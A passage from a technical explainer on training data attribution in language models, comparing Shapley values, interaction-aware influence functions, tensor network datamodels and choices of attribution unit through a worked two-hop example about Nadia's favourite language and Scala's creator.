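| Shapley value | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.397 |

Removing A and A′ together causes a drop of 0.55, but removing either one alone causes no drop. An investigator who tested only single removals would conclude that Nadia's profile did not matter. The effects of the three removals add up to the correct total, 0.58, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

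The interaction between two documents now depends on what else is in the corpus. Between A and B it is 0.55 without A′ and zero with it. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on attributing predictions to parts of a model's input, gives a formula that averages over these cases:

φ(i, j) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S) ],

where n is the number of documents and S runs over every set that excludes i and j. Here it gives 0.275 for A and B, which are complementary, and −0.275 for A and A′, which are redundant.

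Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, show how single removals and Shapley values are related. They define a curve g(t), the average gain from adding a document when each of the others is present with probability t. A raises the probability by 0.55 if B is present and A′ is absent, so

g(t) = 0.55 · t(1 − t).

Removing one document from the full corpus corresponds to t = 1, where the curve is zero because the copy is always present. The Shapley value is the average of the curve from t = 0 to t = 1, which is 0.55/6, or 0.092.

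Shapley values are therefore higher for documents with few substitutes. If there were one profile of Nadia and a hundred interchangeable pages naming Scala's creator, the profile would receive about 0.545 and the hundred pages would share the remaining 0.035. The model needs both facts equally, so anyone using these values to divide payments would have to decide whether that split was fair.

Even exact Shapley values can't show which documents work together. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data, where a model succeeds only if it is trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the values of any two groups add up to 1/2. But the model succeeds completely with four of the six possible pairs and fails with the other two.

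### Adding a joint term to influence functions

Influence functions avoid this retraining, but their standard estimate for a group is just the sum of its members' scores. This follows from two approximations. Let f be the loss on the answer, and let u_A be the inverse Hessian multiplied by the gradient of A's loss. Removing A changes the model's weights θ by about u_A/N, where N is the number of training examples. The first approximation is that removing A and B changes the weights by the sum of the separate changes:

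δ = (1/N)(u_A + u_B).

The second treats the loss as a straight line near the trained model:

f(θ + δ) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀδ = (1/N)∇f(θ)ᵀu_A + (1/N)∇f(θ)ᵀu_B.

The result is the score for A plus the score for B, whatever the two documents contain. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, by Heo and colleagues, keeps the first approximation and replaces the straight line with a curve:

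f(θ + δ) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ.

Here H_f contains the second derivatives of f. Expanding the last term gives one part that depends only on A, one that depends only on B, and a joint part:

joint term = (1/N²) u_Aᵀ H_f u_B.

Because f is a loss, a positive joint term means that removing both documents raises the loss by more than the two separate removals combined, as with copies, and a negative one means that it raises the loss by less, as with complementary facts. A group of 400 examples has 79,800 pairs, but the method can add up the 400 weight changes and apply the formula once instead of processing each pair.

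Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of small models and datasets, including handwritten digits, small photographs and the strength of concrete. For each combination, they formed 50 groups of training examples, usually 400 per group, then retrained the model without each group and measured the change in its average test loss. Summing ordinary influence scores ranked the groups well for some combinations and almost at random for others. Adding the new term gave the best ranking in all six and raised the rank correlation with the retraining results by as much as 0.67. An earlier method, which treated the change in the weights rather than the loss as a curve, was unstable.

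This is good evidence that the term corrects for redundancy, because each group consisted of a random example and the examples for which the model made the most similar predictions. It is much weaker evidence about complementary documents. The method did find some complementary examples, but these were typically similar-looking images with different labels, which together show a classifier the boundary between two categories. Documents A and B complement each other differently, because each supplies a fact the other lacks.

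The same team used the joint term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. They selected 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks, adding one at a time and penalising examples whose effects overlapped with those of examples already chosen. The resulting models averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selecting the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores. On school mathematics problems, selecting by ordinary scores gave 19.4% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for random selection. The joint term added about 50 seconds of computing per task to a process that took 31 GPU-hours.

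Selecting examples one at a time can miss a complementary pair. If neither document lowers the loss by itself, the procedure has no basis for picking either one first, and the joint term can raise the second document's score only after the first is in the set.

### When both documents are necessary

A second-order estimate describes the loss close to the trained model, but removing a necessary fact can produce a model far from it. The estimate's accuracy then depends on the shape of the loss between the two models.

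Suppose a model recalls Nadia's favourite language with strength a and Scala's creator with strength b, where each strength is 1 if the relevant document was in the training data and 0 if it was not. If the model's score for the right answer were a × b, a second-order estimate would be exact. Removing either document alone would lower the score by 1, and the estimated drop from removing both would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

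Probabilities behave differently because they level off near 0 and 1. A more realistic formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3.89 − 4.30ab)),

which gives 0.60 with both documents and 0.02 otherwise. The loss therefore rises by 3.4 whether researchers remove A, B or both. Applying the second-order formula at the trained model, with the exact changes in a and b, gives the following estimates.

| Removed | True rise in loss | Second-order estimate |
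|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| A and B | 3.4 | 10.6 |

The estimates for single documents are reasonable, but the estimate for the pair is three times too large. It also exceeds the sum of the separate estimates, so the method would wrongly classify two complementary documents as redundant. Using the probability instead of the loss gives the joint term the correct sign, but predicts that the probability will fall by 2.8, which is impossible. A second-order term can therefore detect some complementary pairs, but it is not a reliable test for an ability that requires both documents.

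In practice, an estimate also has to predict how the weights would change, which it does by adding two separately calculated changes. *Position* (2025), a paper about combining small, separately trained additions to a model's weights, gives a reason to doubt that adding the changes for two facts enables a model to combine those facts. It considers one addition trained on who is married to whom and another trained on where the spouses live. Its theory suggests that combining the additions would not enable the model to say where a person's spouse lives. The comparison is loose, because influence functions start from a model trained on both facts.

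In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues describe another difficulty. Removing a single document can shift the training step at which every later document appears, and such small differences can lead to a very different final model, even with a fixed random seed. They argue that attribution should predict the whole range of models that repeated training would produce, and they show that influence functions can work better for this than for predicting the result of a single run.

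The average of 0.60 in Nadia's example could hide variation between models. Every model may give the right answer a probability of 0.60, or three fifths of the models may learn to join the facts while the others never do. In the second case, removing A changes how many models learn to join the facts, and a calculation around one trained model can't measure that directly.

Random variation also makes interactions harder to measure than single effects, because an interaction combines four averages instead of two. If the results of individual runs had a standard deviation of 0.10, measuring an interaction with a standard error of 0.005 would take 1,600 training runs for each of the four corpora. An interaction as large as 0.55 would be obvious after a few runs.

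### Predicting the results of training on new subsets

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid assumptions about what happens near one trained model. Researchers divide the training data into units, train a model on each of many random subsets, and record the outcome. They then fit a formula that predicts the outcome for subsets they have not tried. In the simplest, linear version,

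v̂(z) = c + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ,

where zⱼ is 1 if unit j is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and wⱼ is that unit's estimated contribution.

A linear datamodel can't represent Nadia's case. The line that best fits the four outcomes gives A a weight of 0.275 and B a weight of 0.305. It predicts 0.46 with both documents, 0.16 with A alone and −0.12 with neither, which is not a possible probability. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit exact:

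v(z) = 0.02 + 0.03z_B + 0.55z_A z_B.

If the corpus also contains A′, a copy of A, the formula needs a term for all three documents together, and each further copy requires a term for a larger set. For 24 units, a formula with a term for every possible combination has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) coefficients.

The tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues use the fact that many of these coefficients follow a simple pattern. One version represents the outcome as a sum of R products:

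v̂(z) = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ).

With d units, this needs only 2dR numbers, and each product can involve every unit. The case with the copy needs just two products:

v(z) = (0.02 + 0.58z_B) − 0.55z_B(1 − z_A)(1 − z_A′).

The second product removes 0.55 if B is present but both copies of A are absent. A third copy of A would only add another factor to this product. Heidari and colleagues prove a similar result for questions with many hops. If each question requires a particular set of facts and every fact comes from a single group of documents, the method never needs more products than questions, however many facts each question requires. A second version of the method multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each unit. It works best when units that supply the same fact are next to each other in the chain.

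To test this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow chains of three additions, such as from 2 to 6 to 13 to 16. The symbols for two of the additions were optional, and each could be learned from any of three interchangeable groups of training examples. The two symbols appeared in separate training examples but in the same test chain. The corpus had 24 optional groups in total. The table shows results for datamodels each fitted to 1,024 subsets of these groups, about 0.006% of all possible subsets. An error of 1 on new subsets means that a datamodel did no better than always predicting the average outcome.

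| Datamodel | Error on new subsets | Error in predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach an addition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Up to pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Up to sets of three | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain of matrices | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The tensor networks predicted results for new subsets much better than the other methods did, but the joint removals were harder to predict. The last column shows differences in log probability, so even the best datamodel was typically off by about a factor of four in the probability of the right answer.

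In a similar experiment with 12 groups, a different pair of groups taught each of three additions. Removing any single group had no effect, so single removals didn't show which groups mattered. Eight of the 220 possible sets of three groups contained everything a question needed. Researchers ranked all 220 sets by the size of their predicted three-way interaction and measured how close the useful ones came to the top, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. After 160 new subsets, the tensor network (the chain of matrices) scored 0.76 and a datamodel with terms for up to three groups scored 0.32. Finding interactions more accurately did not make the tensor network better at choosing useful data. When the task was to choose sets of four groups that would work well, the simpler datamodel was right every time and the tensor network 98% of the time.

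In an experiment with a real language model, the tensor network improved less on the linear datamodel. The researchers adapted the test in which Huang's team taught models arbitrary connections between facts about invented people. They used five pairs of document groups. In each pair, one group gave the sport that four people played, and the other gave the music associated with them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B 96 times on different selections of documents. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation in new results, and a single tensor network explained 67%. Both the tensor network and a datamodel with terms for pairs identified four of the five expected pairs.

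The main drawback of these methods is the repeated training. The experiment with 24 groups used almost 4,000 training runs, counting three random seeds and the runs kept for testing. This is practical for small transformers or brief fine-tuning, but pretraining a leading model a thousand times to investigate one answer is infeasible. Once the runs are complete, the same fitted formula can estimate Shapley values, interactions and the effects of removing any group.

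### Pooling scores across a group

AirRep avoids new training runs for each investigation by learning from a large set of runs in advance. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each. They then trained a text encoder to predict which subsets would give the lowest loss on a given question. If s_i is the similarity between the question and example i, AirRep scores a group as

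score = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ, where αᵢ = e^|sᵢ| / Σⱼ e^|sⱼ|.

The weights α give more importance to the examples most relevant to the question. On four sets of instruction-tuning data, AirRep's average rank correlation with the actual results was 0.26. Without this weighting it was 0.20, and the best gradient method in the comparison reached 0.18. AirRep also needs much less computing once trained. Even counting the computing needed to train it from scratch, it used less in total than a gradient method after about 475,000 examples.

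AirRep's weights are positive and sum to 1, so a group's score is a weighted average of its members' scores. The formula can represent that a copy of A adds little, but it can't give A and B together a score above the higher of their individual scores. This limitation matters for two-hop questions, though it may rarely matter for the random groups of 1,000 examples on which Sun and colleagues tested AirRep. They tested it only on fine-tuning data.

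### The missing two-hop benchmark

To test whether a method can trace Nadia's answer, researchers would need questions that a model answers immediately by joining two facts from separate, known documents. They would also need to retrain the model without each fact separately, and without both together. No published benchmark appears to provide all of this.

The experiments by Heidari and colleagues come closest. Separate groups of examples taught the additions in each chain, and the researchers retrained a model for every subset they used. But their models wrote down each intermediate number before continuing, so they did not have to join facts in a single forward pass. The experiment with sports and music used ordinary language, but it tested whether a model learned a general pattern from several people, not whether it joined two facts through a bridge entity.

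Other recent tests have different aims. For their benchmark, Yu and colleagues generate between 1 and 50 documents for each fact and fine-tune a model on them. This is useful for studying redundancy, since the number of documents for each fact is known. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses four standard datasets (two of images, one of paired questions and sentences, and one of Wikipedia text), none of which labels pairs of documents that a model must combine. *Position* does keep the two hops of each question in separate training sets, but it uses them to test combinations of weight changes, not attribution methods.

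A benchmark of this kind is difficult to build because models often fail to combine the facts. When the two facts were invented and appeared in separate documents, the models that Balesni's team tested showed no joint effect to trace. The models did better when the second fact was real, but its sources were somewhere in the pretraining data, where researchers could not easily remove them. The looped models that Zhang's team trained from scratch may avoid this problem, because they usually combined even facts that had appeared only on their own, and they are small enough to retrain many times. Researchers could remove each fact in turn, then both, and check whether an attribution method predicts the results.

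### Too many groups to search

Even with a perfect way to measure a group's joint effect, we would still have to find the right group. The web corpus that Chang and colleagues searched has 365 million passages, which form about 67 quadrillion pairs. There are far more groups of three or more. Just 100 documents have about 10³⁰ subsets, so calculating exact Shapley values by retraining on each one is impossible.

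The usual shortcut is to score documents individually and then test combinations of the highest-scoring ones. A thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs, which is few enough to score with a gradient-based formula but too many to test by retraining. The shortcut works for complementary documents if removing either one has a large effect, as it does for A and B when they are the only sources of their facts. It can fail for redundant documents, because each may score too low on its own to be selected.

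An investigator who suspects which facts an answer depends on can compare far fewer corpora. For Nadia's question, they could put every page that gives her favourite language in one collection and every page that names Scala's creator in another, then keep or remove each collection as a whole. This leaves four corpora to compare, or eight for a question with three facts. The investigator has to find all the relevant pages, including indirect ones, because a missed page could keep the fact available after the rest are removed. The method would also miss documents that taught the model how to join facts in general, unless the investigator put those in a separate collection.

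## Choosing the unit: token, passage, document, sequence or group

An attribution method assigns scores to units of training data. For Nadia's answer, the unit could be the word "Scala" in document A, the sentence around it, the whole profile, the training sequence that contained it, or every page that gives her favourite language. The choice of unit can affect whether an investigator finds A at all, even if the model and the scoring formula stay the same.

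### Tokens

The loss on a document is the average of the losses at its tokens, so a gradient method can divide the document's score in the same way:

score(d) = (1/T) Σₜ score(xₜ).

In A, most of the useful score should fall on "Scala", because that is where the model learned about Nadia's taste. Suppose "Scala" scores 8 and the profile's other 199 tokens score zero. A's average is then 0.04, so an irrelevant page whose tokens each score 0.1, perhaps because it resembles the question in style, would rank above it.

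Yu and colleagues call this dilution and study it with a benchmark, CATT. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as that a function f2 returns v2 for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents for each fact in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The model then had to complete prompts such as "The output of f2(67) is", wording that appeared in none of the documents. For a fact with N documents, the researchers measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02 for any N.

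As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero when the researchers added distractors, one-line documents that copied the question's wording and ended in the right value but described a different function. BM25 did well throughout, because each function's name appears only in documents about that function.

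Averaging over the document causes only part of the problem. The usual loss at a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

If the trained model predicts "Scala" in document A with a probability of 0.99, the factor (1 − p) shrinks that token's gradient to 1% of its log-odds gradient. A token predicted with a probability of 0.20 keeps 80% of its log-odds gradient. So the better the model has learned the fact in A, the less the key word counts towards A's score.

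The researchers therefore computed gradients from the log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows recall for the simplest method, a dot product of gradients, with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The first figure is no better than chance, because the distractors double the number of documents. Averaged over all the datasets, the two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the dot product, and the gains for four other methods fell in between.

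The log-odds gradient also helped on an older benchmark of real facts, where the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents selected by the original TRAK lowered accuracy by 8%, while removing those selected by TRAK with the log-odds gradient lowered it by 40%. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed results on this benchmark by at most six percentage points in either direction. Top-token scoring probably helps most when a few words in a long text carry the fact. An investigator also has to choose how many tokens to keep, usually without an answer key to check the choice.

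For Nadia's question, token scores could direct an investigator to "Scala" in A and "Martin Odersky" in B, but they are harder to interpret as causes. A token's score concerns the model's prediction of that token, so "Nadia" might score close to zero in A even though the update could not have linked Scala to her without her name. Grosse and colleagues also caution that a token's score does not equal the effect of deleting it.

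CATT's success with distractors may not carry over to two-hop questions either. A distractor has the question's wording and the right answer but the wrong subject. So does document B, "The creator of Scala is Martin Odersky", which differs from the question and answer about Nadia only in naming Scala directly. A method that ranks distractors low might therefore rank B low too. The benchmark does not test this, because each of its facts has documents that state it completely. Yu and colleagues leave answers that draw on scattered facts to future work.

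### Suppressing tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to reduce toxic language by changing the training data. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, split into 2,048-token sequences, and used EK-FAC to estimate each sequence's influence on toxic completions. Then they removed the most influential sequences and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

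A 2,048-token sequence may contain one abusive sentence among many harmless ones, so the researchers scored individual tokens instead. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless completions from its score, which lowers the scores of common words such as "the". They selected the high-scoring tokens and one neighbour on each side, about 2% of all tokens, and trained new models to make them less probable. To measure toxicity, they generated 25 completions for each prompt and averaged the worst completion's score across prompts. This average fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 in four models with up to about a billion weights.

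The smaller unit does not explain the whole difference, because the researchers removed the sequences but penalised the tokens, and only the token scores included the subtraction. A further experiment, on a model with 410 million weights, separated the effect of the penalty. Toxicity fell from 0.57 to 0.30 when training merely ignored the selected 2% of tokens, and to 0.14 when it penalised them. Ignoring the tokens therefore cut toxicity by nearly half, a larger reduction than the smaller model showed when half of its sequences were removed.

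Small changes in the width of the selection had a large effect. Without neighbouring tokens, 43% of prompts led to at least one toxic completion. The share fell to 9% with one neighbour on each side but rose to 45% with two, probably because the selection then included too much harmless text.

A developer could use the same technique on document A, ignoring the loss at "Scala" and training normally on the rest of Nadia's profile. But the word would still be in the sequence, so the model could use it when predicting later text. If the profile later included a sentence about Nadia meeting the language's creator, Martin Odersky, training on that sentence could still link her to him.

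### Passages, documents and sequences

A passage is usually the smallest unit that a person can read and check. One sentence from A can state the first fact in full, whereas the word "Scala" alone can't. But fixed-length passages may separate Nadia's name at the top of her profile from the later sentence "her favourite language is Scala".

Overlapping passages make such cuts less likely, but they also repeat text. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 256-token windows, each starting 128 tokens after the previous one. Most of the text therefore appeared in two windows, so the score for a single window can understate the importance of its text.

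The same experiments suggest that the right size of unit depends on what the investigator wants to explain. The researchers ranked the windows by their estimated influence on a generated text, trained the model for one step on the top windows, and measured the change in the text's probability. For encyclopedic text, the top window changed the probability by 134%, and the top 20 changed it by 77%. For literary text, the change grew from 98% with one window to 471% with 20. The researchers conclude that influence on style is typically spread over many passages. The literary results are noisy, since even random windows changed the probability by 43% to 54%. If learning to join facts resembles learning a style, a search for a single passage that accounts for this ability will probably fail.

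Authors publish whole documents and website owners withdraw them, so document scores suit decisions about whole pages. These scores are less useful for explaining Nadia's answer, because Document B is an encyclopedia article that may contain hundreds of facts, and its score does not show which of them mattered.

The training sequence is the unit to score when packing has put document A before document B and attention can cross between them. Scoring the documents separately would miss any direct link between Nadia and Odersky. Otherwise, a sequence score mixes A's influence with that of the unrelated documents packed with it.

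### Groups by topic and format

Scores for single documents are often too noisy to interpret, which is one reason to average them over larger groups. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, did this for OLMo3-7B, an open model. They sorted its training corpus into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million in total. They used TrackStar to estimate each sampled document's influence on four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology.

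Across the 576 groups, influence scores for SocialIQA correlated at most 0.22 with those for any other test, while scores for the other three tests correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The group with the most positive influence on SocialIQA was pages about literature in a customer support format, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average group. For the other three tests, the same group scored between 1.9 and 7.3 standard deviations below average.

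The researchers checked these estimates by making the model unlearn influential documents. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a companion page to the study, reports that they compared unlearning the 200 highest-scoring documents in each topic with unlearning 1,000 random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. On the two knowledge tests the difference was 0.2 points or less, and on ARC-Challenge unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

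The SocialIQA result supports the ranking of documents within a topic. It is weaker evidence for the map of 576 groups, because Matlin and colleagues did not unlearn any whole group. When they repeated the study with two other models and their corpora, they again found that unlearning had selective effects, but the maps differed between corpora.

A map like this can't explain Nadia's answer. The sample contains less than 0.5% of the corpus's 1.26 billion distinct documents, so it would probably leave out her profile. Even if the sample included A, A's score would be averaged with up to 9,999 others. The map might show that software documentation helps with questions about programming languages, which could be useful to a developer deciding what kinds of text to collect.

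Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that broad groups can also hide opposing effects. Suppose a group of personal web pages contains 100 that each raise the log probability of "Martin Odersky" by 0.1 and 100 that each lower it by 0.1, perhaps because they say that Nadia prefers Python. The group's average effect is zero, the same as for 200 irrelevant pages. Deleting the whole group might leave the answer unchanged, while deleting either half could change it greatly. Reporting the positive and negative influence separately would reveal the conflict.

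Averaging over questions can hide effects in the same way. The customer support pages about literature had the highest score on one of the four tests, but their standardised scores average only about 0.3 across all four. A developer who looked only at the average would think the group unremarkable.

### Groups built around a fact

Grouping by fact fits two-hop questions better than grouping by topic. CATT's answer key suggests how to do this, since it lists every differently worded document that teaches a given fact. For Nadia's question, one group would contain all paraphrases of A's statement and another all paraphrases of B's.

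To build such groups from a real corpus, software would have to:

- extract triplets from each passage, such as (Nadia, favourite programming language, Scala)
- recognise different names for the same entity, so that "Odersky" and "Scala's Swiss-based designer" match
- put all passages with the same triplet into one group
- link two groups when the target of one triplet is the source of the other

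The bridge entity, Scala, links the two groups here. An investigator could start from Nadia, follow the links to Odersky, and then measure the joint effect of the groups along that path.

Some documents don't fit this scheme neatly. A page that mentions both Nadia and Odersky could have created a direct link between them, so it needs its own group. The encyclopedia article belongs to one group for each fact it contains, and an investigator who wants to remove only one of those facts has to delete only the passage that states it. Extraction will also miss facts that a text only implies.

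Each fact group also needs a joint score instead of a sum of document scores. Fact groups appear to be untested for tracing two-hop answers, so it is unclear how well automatic extraction would work on a web corpus.

### Dividing the answer

The output needs a unit as well. "Martin Odersky" consists of at least two tokens. To produce "Martin", the model has to identify Scala's creator. Once "Martin" is in the text, any model whose training data often includes the full name can predict "Odersky" fairly easily. A score for the whole name may therefore credit pages that taught the model only how the name continues. Scoring the first token separately avoids this.

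An investigator can also replace the two-hop question with its two facts and trace each one:

f₁ = log p("Scala" | "Nadia's favourite programming language is")

f₂ = log p("Martin Odersky" | "The creator of Scala is").

A should have a strong influence on f₁, and B should share the influence on f₂ with other pages about Scala. Text search also becomes easier, because both queries now contain "Scala", which was missing from the original question and answer.

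This division assumes that the model went from Nadia to Scala and from Scala to Odersky. If it instead learned a direct link from a page that mentions Nadia and Odersky together, the two searches will still return A and B, which support the answer but may not have influenced it. The investigator can test whether the model used the bridge by changing it inside the model, as Lindsey's team did when they replaced Texas with California. If replacing Scala with Python changes the answer to Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, the model is using the bridge.

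It also helps to trace the whole question and compare the results with those for its two halves. A page that ranks high for the whole question but for neither half may have taught the model a direct link, or may have taught it to join facts. The score for f₂ is only approximate even when the model does take the assumed route, because it may use a different copy of B's fact for the second hop than when asked for that fact directly.

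Another possibility is to trace a state inside the model instead of its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the output in the influence formula with

f(x) = v · h(x),

where h(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer and v is a direction that represents a concept. They used this to find the fine-tuning examples that made models express "evil" attitudes. Removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions, on all four datasets they tried.

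For Nadia's question, v could represent Scala, and h(x) could be the hidden state at the end of "Nadia's favourite programming language". Only the layers up to that point affect h(x), so the score would cover only the first lookup. This would separate the two lookups without rewriting the question, but Kowal and colleagues did not test it on factual questions of this kind.

The unit can also be a component of the network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training samples most influenced induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue repeated patterns. When they prevented small models from learning from the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total), the heads formed later or more weakly. Ignoring the same number of random samples had almost no effect. But the heads eventually became about as strong as in normal training.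 If the components that perform the second lookup develop similarly, some documents may speed up their formation without being necessary for it.

### Matching the unit to the purpose

In a position paper, Matlin and colleagues recommend matching the unit of attribution to the unit of intervention, meaning whatever the investigator plans to change. They cite the work on toxicity as a mismatch, because scores for long stretches of text were a poor guide to removing short toxic phrases. They report no new experiments, but the rule follows from the definition of influence, which depends on the change being made. The table applies the rule to four common purposes.

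| Purpose | Planned action | Unit to score | For Nadia's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a source | Show a reader the evidence | Passages, in sets where necessary | One sentence from A with one from B |
| Explaining an answer | Change the data and see whether the answer changes | Groups of passages that state the same fact | All statements of her favourite language, and all statements of Scala's creator |
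| Removing knowledge | Delete or suppress text, then retrain | Every passage or token that teaches the fact | "Scala", wherever a page gives it as her favourite language |
| Crediting authors | Pay for or license a collection | All the works of one author or publisher | Nadia's website and the encyclopedia |

Finding a source depends on support, so the investigator may not need influence scores. But the search must return passages in sets, because a reader who saw only B would have no reason to believe the answer.

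A fact group is more informative than a single page for explaining an answer, because other pages may duplicate that page. Tracing the answer to passages or tokens within the group can then show which words mattered.

To remove an answer that depends on two facts, the developer also has to decide which fact to delete. Deleting every statement about Nadia's favourite language affects only questions about her. Deleting every statement about Scala's creator would also prevent the answer, but the model would lose that fact for everyone who asks about Scala. In either case, the developer should retrain the model and ask the two-hop question again, because the remaining text may still imply the missing fact.

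Payment usually goes to people and companies, so a token is too small a unit for allocating it. A publisher's collection may supply both facts, and the effect of the whole collection can then be much larger than the sum of its pages' individual effects. The collection's effect can also be close to zero if other publishers state the same facts, though Shapley values would still give the publisher a share. None of these measurements settles whether the developer was entitled to use the text, and Matlin and colleagues point out that evidence of a contribution is not permission to train on contested data.
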